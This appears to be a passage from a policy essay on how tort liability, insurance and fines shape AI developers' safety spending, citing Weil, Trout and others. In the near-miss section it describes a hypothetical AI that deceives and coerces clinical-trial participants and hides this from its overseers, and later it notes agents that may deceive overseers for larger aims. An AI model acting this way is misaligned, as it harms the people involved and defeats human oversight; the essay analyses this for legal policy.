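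Negligence law can, in principle, produce the same spending as strict liability. If a court knows that $230,000 is the right amount, it can excuse developers that spend it and make those that spend less pay for all the harm. The developer will spend $230,000, because spending less would cost it more in total. The victims then bear the remaining $100,000.

But courts do not know the right amount, and much of the relevant work is hard to see. Suppose a developer faces two separate risks, each like the one in the example. The first is slow braking, which any test track would reveal. The second is a tendency to misread unusual roadworks, caused by the developer's choice of training examples. If a court can judge only the brakes, the developer spends $230,000 on them and nothing on the training examples, leaving $1.1 million in expected harm. If the developer bore a full share of both risks, it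 would spend $460,000 and leave $200,000 in expected harm.

Shavell gives similar examples. A court would struggle to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how much testing a new material needs. It will set some standards too high and others too low, and overlook some precautions. A strictly liable manufacturer has to pay for accidents whichever precaution it neglected, so it has a reason to consider all of them.

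Victims of other AI systems have the same trouble. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article by law professor Gabriel Weil, points out that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Declining to build the system doesn't count as such a step under current US law.

*Operational Agency* suggests revealing the hidden choices by treating a system's safeguards, provision for human oversight and training constraints as evidence of how careful the developer was. This would help when the company has kept records and has to hand them over, but it could not help much with a precaution that nobody in the courtroom has thought of. The computer driver proposal avoids the problem by comparing the car's driving with a careful person's, so the jury doesn't need to know how the developer trained the system.

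Legal protections for companies that meet a fixed standard weaken the incentive further. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that a liability shield gives developers a reason to do only what earns it. Utah's complete defence for driving systems that complied with the state of the art is open to this criticism, because a developer that matches its competitors gains little in court by doing more.

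Strict liability has costs too. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it would pay for losses that victims' own insurance already covers, and that the higher total cost of insurance could outweigh any gain in safety. That objection has most force for small injuries, where health insurance may cover much of the loss. There is also little direct evidence on how liability affects AI developers. In other industries, greater liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety, according to research cited by Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

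### Harm larger than the company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its share is 0.1 even if a court holds it responsible for all of it. In the example, the developer stops spending on safety at that share. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies are less careful when they could not pay for the harm they cause. Requiring them to buy insurance can reduce this problem.

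A developer would have even less reason to be careful if its AI system were a legal person with little money and victims could not sue anyone else.

Trout and Weil seem to disagree about whether the leading AI companies are judgment-proof, though both can be right because they consider harms of different sizes. Trout finds little sign that the companies are judgment-proof, but he considers harms up to roughly the limit of commercial insurance, which he puts at no more than $20 billion for one company. Weil worries about far larger disasters. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times that limit, and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. A major developer may be able to pay for a very bad cyberattack but not for a pandemic that its model helped to start.

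Since nobody can collect damages on that scale, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to make developers pay after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and has trouble finding volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

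The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay about 200 times as much as it would for the injuries alone.

US law would have to change first, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and judges are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victims' actual losses. Courts would also find it very hard to establish whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% or, say, 0.002%, and the lower figure would cut the extra payment from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. That is a fair answer to supporters of other regulation, but the probability would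 still be just as hard to estimate.

More worryingly, developers might learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. In the clinical trial example, a developer could train its system not to deceive patients in medical trials, but the system might still deceive people for larger aims. Weil acknowledged this danger in the comments on the earlier summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the punitive damages depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. He also conceded that the scheme would deter little if developers expected few near misses.

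Weil also wants compulsory insurance, the main proposal of his 2026 essay. In the spending model, an insurer restores the developer's full share if it lowers the premium whenever the system becomes safer. With a flat premium, the developer would have no reason to spend anything. The insurer therefore needs to inspect the developer's work closely, and has reason to because its own money is at risk. Weil accepts, though, that the insurer would also be judgment-proof in the most extreme disasters.

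He suggests that developers might share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money if a specified disaster occurred. Each arrangement would raise more money than a single company has, but not enough to cover a loss of several trillion dollars.

### Small fines and hidden breaches

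Fines can also fail simply because they are too small or too rarely imposed. Suppose a car running a red light causes $500 of harm on average, police notice one violation in ten, and the ticket is $200. The company then pays an average of $20 per violation, or a 0.04 share of the harm. Unless damages or lost customers add to that, it would spend nothing on the problem. San Francisco's parking fines seem to have had similarly little influence on Waymo.

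Raising the fine or catching more violations would increase the share. Regulators can also suspend a permit, as California did with Cruise, which can cost a company far more than the harm from one accident. But any penalty that depends on detection also gives the company a reason to avoid being caught.

In the model, a developer with a share of 1 spends $230,000 on safety and expects to pay $100,000 in damages. Suppose that keeping fewer test records would halve the chance that victims prove their claims. The developer's share would fall to 0.5, and it would cut safety spending to $161,000. It would still expect to pay $100,000 in damages, because the expected harm would double while its share halved. Keeping fewer records would therefore save the developer $69,000 and add $100,000 to the expected harm.

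After an accident, the temptation is even greater, because the developer has already spent the money for safety and can avoid the whole penalty by concealing the cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers for this reason, and hide the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports that this has happened with cyber insurance. When the findings are hidden, other companies cannot learn from the failure.

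A separate penalty for concealment helps if it exceeds what the company could save by concealing. Britain's information offences do this partly by threatening individual managers with prison. Another approach is to reduce what companies lose by reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends letting them report incidents anonymously to a government database that publishes general lessons. Engineers elsewhere would benefit from these reports, but a victim could not use them to find out whom to sue.

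### What the developer aligns the system to

So far, "safer" has meant causing less harm. But developers respond to what they have to pay for, which differs between legal rules.

Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on. The car has room to edge over the stop line and let the ambulance through. The traffic code, read literally, may require the car to stay where it is. A careful human would probably check that the junction was clear and move forward. The developer's specification might require the car to wait and contact a remote operator.

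A developer that worries mainly about traffic tickets has a reason to make its car follow the letter of the traffic code. The law strengthens that incentive when it deems software to be the driver for traffic compliance and a company can be cited for violations. Rules are easy to test and enforce, but they do not cover every situation, and human drivers and police officers have always used some judgement in applying them.

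Britain's safety standard and the computer driver proposal both use careful human driving as the benchmark. That benchmark would favour letting the ambulance through, but it is harder to write into software or check in advance. It also excuses a machine for failing to avoid a crash that only a machine could have avoided.

The law on manufacturing defects compares a product with its intended design, so if a car was designed to wait, its waiting would not be a manufacturing defect. On its own, this rule would reward developers for setting low requirements for their systems.

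Strict liability does not require any of these benchmarks, because the developer pays for harm however the car behaved. But it covers only harm that the law compensates. If the patient in the ambulance gets worse because of the delay, it may be impossible to prove that the car was responsible, so the developer will have little financial incentive to prevent that harm. Weil makes a similar point about political disinformation and election interference, for which tort law offers no compensation.

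All of this assumes that the developer can control what the system does. Making a car stop at a red light is mostly a matter of effort, but there may be no reliable way to keep an agent from deceiving its overseers. In the model, this difficulty corresponds to a low k. If it took $1 million instead of $100,000 to remove 63% of the risk, even a developer with a share of 1 would spend nothing, because the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar.

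Liability can still affect whether the developer releases the system. If the developer must pay for $1 million of expected harm, it will release the system only if it expects to earn more than that. Under a negligence rule, it could argue that no reasonable precaution existed, pay nothing, and release the system even if it expects to earn less. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes the general principle, which also comes from Shavell's work, that negligence and strict liability both encourage care, but only strict liability also influences how much of the risky activity people do.

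Strict liability also encourages the developer to look for a better method, as Weil argues. But Trout notes that safety research has high initial costs and that its results benefit competitors. If one developer pays to find a way to detect deception in AI systems, its rivals might copy it for free. Liability alone will therefore produce too little of this research, even if every developer pays in full for the harm it causes, so there is a good case for public funding as well.

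### Why inventor and author rulings have less effect

The model has little bearing on inventors and authors, because naming the inventor of a molecule or the author of a picture hardly changes who pays if the molecule or picture hurts someone. If a drug designed with AI poisons patients, they can sue the company that sold it, no matter who the patent names as inventor. A court that refused to recognise DABUS as an inventor did not change anyone's share of that harm.

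These rulings change income, because a drug company that cannot get a patent on a molecule expects to earn less from it and so may pay less for the AI system that found it. That could slightly reduce investment in such systems, whether the molecules they find are safe or dangerous. The developer gains nothing by making the system more careful, because a patent depends on whether the invention is new, useful and non-obvious, and on who conceived it.

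Requiring a human contribution might have a small benefit. A chemist who wants to be named as the inventor has a reason to examine an AI system's suggestions and change them, and might notice that one is toxic. But she could meet the legal test by making a molecule work better without checking its safety. An artist who repaints part of an AI-generated image to get copyright has even less reason to look for anything harmful.

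The effect on disclosure could harm safety. Some applicants, including those in patent cases, have a reason to play down what the software did. If they do, the public record understates how much AI systems can invent without help. An accurate record would help a regulator judge whether a model could also design a weapon, although a developer's own tests should reveal more than its customers' patent applications.

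Copyright law puts pressure on developers when their systems copy other people's work. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for reproducing song lyrics, which gives the company a reason to stop its models from memorising them. The court based liability on the rules on infringement and did not need to decide whether ChatGPT was an author.

Scientific journals are a partial exception, because they require authors to answer for their papers. They refuse to list a chatbot as an author, so a person's reputation remains at stake, and that person has a reason to check what the chatbot wrote. The scientist can correct the paper or choose another chatbot but usually cannot retrain the model. This affects the developer only if enough scientists stop paying for a system that makes things up.
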